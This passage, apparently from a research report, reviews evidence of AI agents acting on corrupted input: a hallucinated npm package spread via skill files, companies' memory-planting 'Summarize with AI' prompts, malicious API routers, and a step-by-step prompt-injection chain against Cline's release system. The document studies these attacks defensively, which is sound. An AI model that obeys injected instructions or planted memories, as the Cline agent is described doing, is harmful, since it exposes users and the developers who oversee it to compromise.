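*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen) describes an ordinary failure that spread without an attacker. In October 2025, someone uploaded 47 model-written skill files, which are text files containing instructions for agents on how to do particular jobs. At least two of them included an instruction to run react-codeshift, a program that did not exist. A model had apparently blended the names of two real tools.

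By January 2026, the name was in 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People had spread it to most of them, since nearly all were direct copies of the original, and one user had copied the file into more than 30 projects.

Anyone can register an unused name in npm, the public registry from which agents would have fetched the program. Eriksen registered this name and published an empty package, so no one was harmed. An attacker who registered it first could have run code on any machine whose agent followed the instructions in the file.

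Eriksen also used the package to look for agents that were following the instruction. He says a package nobody uses normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, mostly from automated scanners, and then none. This one got about 74 on the first day and 12 over the next five days, and he attributes those 12 to agents. That is plausible, but the number is small, and a few curious people could account for some of the downloads.

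### Attempts to plant recommendations

The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found were real attempts at manipulation by ordinary businesses, not hackers. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in finance, health, law and other fields, including one company that sold security products. All the prompts included instructions to remember something for later, and the most aggressive ones contained whole passages of advertising. Free software can generate such buttons, so a company needs little skill to add one to its website.

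Microsoft counted prompts but not how many people clicked, how many memories changed or how many recommendations shifted as a result, so it reported no success rate. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft has added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and in several cases could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Some of the 50 prompts may therefore have had no effect.

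Microsoft illustrates the danger with a story it labels hypothetical, in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a memory planted in an AI assistant. Search Engine Journal opens an article with much the same story, told as if it had happened. Anyone counting real cases would have to trace each report to its source.

The article also contains some evidence that a deployed assistant will repeat what a company writes about itself. The marketing agency Nectiv published a page for AI systems saying that it works with brands earning over $30 million a year, a detail that appeared nowhere else on its site. Within 48 hours, ChatGPT was citing the page and repeating the detail. This was a single test reported by the agency itself, and the detail was presumably true. But ChatGPT apparently relied on that one page, so a false detail could have spread the same way.

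According to the article, Google has clarified that its rules against search spam also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers.

### Services that alter a model's answers

Many agents reach a model through an API router, a service that forwards requests to several model developers. The router can read and change everything that passes through it.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers, 28 bought from online shops and 400 collected free from public communities. Nine of them, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into responses. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency from the researchers. These were real attacks, although the only known targets were the researchers' own test accounts.

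Nine out of 428 routers is about 2%. The true share in this market could be higher, because two of the routers used triggers to avoid detection, for example by altering responses only under certain conditions, and a short test could easily miss others like them. But the sample came from small online sellers and free services, so the figure doesn't apply to the routers that large companies run for themselves.

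*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that the study counted malicious routers but didn't observe the agents that received altered responses. Those agents would have had little chance of noticing the changes. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, reports that the study tested four agent frameworks, including Claude Code and Codex, and that none checked whether a response had been changed on the way. No major model provider signed its tool calls, so the frameworks had no signature to check.

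Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy routers and recorded the traffic that passed through them. It included 440 Codex sessions that exposed 99 credentials. In 401 sessions, the agent could act without asking for approval, so an altered command would have run before anyone saw it.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers selling access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They checked 3,332 responses and found no confirmed malicious insertions. This is compatible with the earlier result: if 2.1% of routers inserted code, a random sample of 20 would include no such router about 65% of the time. The requests were simple, separate questions about code and installation, which may not trigger an attack that waits for credentials or a longer task. Wu and colleagues warn against combining their rates with those of the earlier study.

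Seven of the ten low-price routers gave measurably different answers from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. In the worst case, a router selling Opus 5 answered 41% of the test questions correctly, while the official service answered all of them. The researchers had chosen questions that cheaper models tend to get wrong, so the gap in everyday work would probably be smaller.

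The router may have substituted a weaker model, but altered instructions or settings could have had the same effect. If it did substitute one, a company could end up using a weak reader like those in the Claude Code and Codex tests without having chosen it. Four routers also returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, although none did so in a second round of tests 11 to 18 days later. The cause is unknown, so these differences are better classed as unexplained failures than as attacks.

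### A tampered software release

The case closest to real harm is an attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installations. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent running on Claude to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how an attacker could get from the title of a report to Cline's release system:

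1. The title tells the agent to install a helper tool, which is really the attacker's program.
2. This program floods the project's cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse, until GitHub deletes the genuine files. It then puts doctored files in their place.
3. The nightly release job loads the doctored files, which send the attacker the credentials for publishing Cline.

Khan tried the first step on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the program every time. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply to several messages, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm credential. On 17 February, someone used the remaining one to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the agent that AgentWorm had attacked on an isolated network.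 This version was available for about eight hours.

Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), describes the effect on users as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the release was unchanged. Cline has stopped using agents to sort reports and no longer lets jobs with publishing credentials use the cache. It also now tests old credentials directly to confirm that they no longer work, whereas in February it relied on a management page that showed no active credentials.

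The attack probably began with the sorting agent, but neither account confirms this. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the agent the most obvious way in but says the attacker's first step is unclear. The AI Incident Database lists the case as a suspected cache-poisoning attack.

Even if the attack began with the agent, the agent was the only model involved. It would have followed an outsider's instruction, and ordinary software would have carried out the remaining steps. The case shows how much damage a prompt injection can do, but it isn't an example of one model relying on another's false report.

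### What the record lacks

None of these cases documents the whole sequence in the payment example, where one model's false report leads another to act and somebody loses money.

| Evidence | Kind | Did it affect systems in ordinary use? | Did a model act on corrupted text? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs | Ordinary failures | No | Yes, on its own or another agent's errors | None |
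| Bedrock and Now Assist | Demonstrations | No, only test set-ups | Yes | None |
| Invented package name | Ordinary failure | Yes | Probably | None |
| Planted recommendations | Attempts by companies | Yes | Not measured | None recorded |
| API routers | Attacks | Yes, the routers were on offer to the public | Not observed | Theft from the researchers |
| Cline release | Attack | Yes | Probably | Unwanted software on users' machines |

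The available reports also rarely give the totals needed to work out how common these problems are. Microsoft doesn't say how many links it reviewed to find its 50 prompts, and nobody knows how many agents read the skill files. The router study does give a proportion, but its sample doesn't represent the routers most companies use. Accidental errors that nobody challenges rarely get reported.

In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers weren't using the technique broadly yet and that most examples came from researchers. His view deserves some weight because people who work in security seldom gain by playing down a threat. But it depends on who counts as an attacker, since the 31 companies Microsoft identified were already trying to plant memories.

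Kasabji also explains that an attack would be hard to notice because there may be no malware, stolen password or compromised account to find, and the effect may come weeks later. Investigators could also mistake the effects of a planted memory for a fault in the model, as in the tests by Ahad and colleagues.

A low count is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare. If investigators recognised 2% of attacks, there would be a 5% chance that they had missed all of 148 attacks. The 2% is an assumption, and the real figure probably depends on what the attacker wants. A supplier whose payment went to a fraudster will eventually complain, and somebody will look for the cause, but a company that chooses a slightly worse supplier because of a planted memory may never suspect anything. If theft through planted memories were widespread, some cases would probably have come to light, but their use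 for quiet promotion could already be common.

Kasabji advises companies to record the source and date of everything an assistant stores in memory. With these records, a company could take a random sample of its agents' memories, compare each one with its source, and count how many were false and how many had influenced an action. The count would include accidental errors, which a list of known attacks leaves out.
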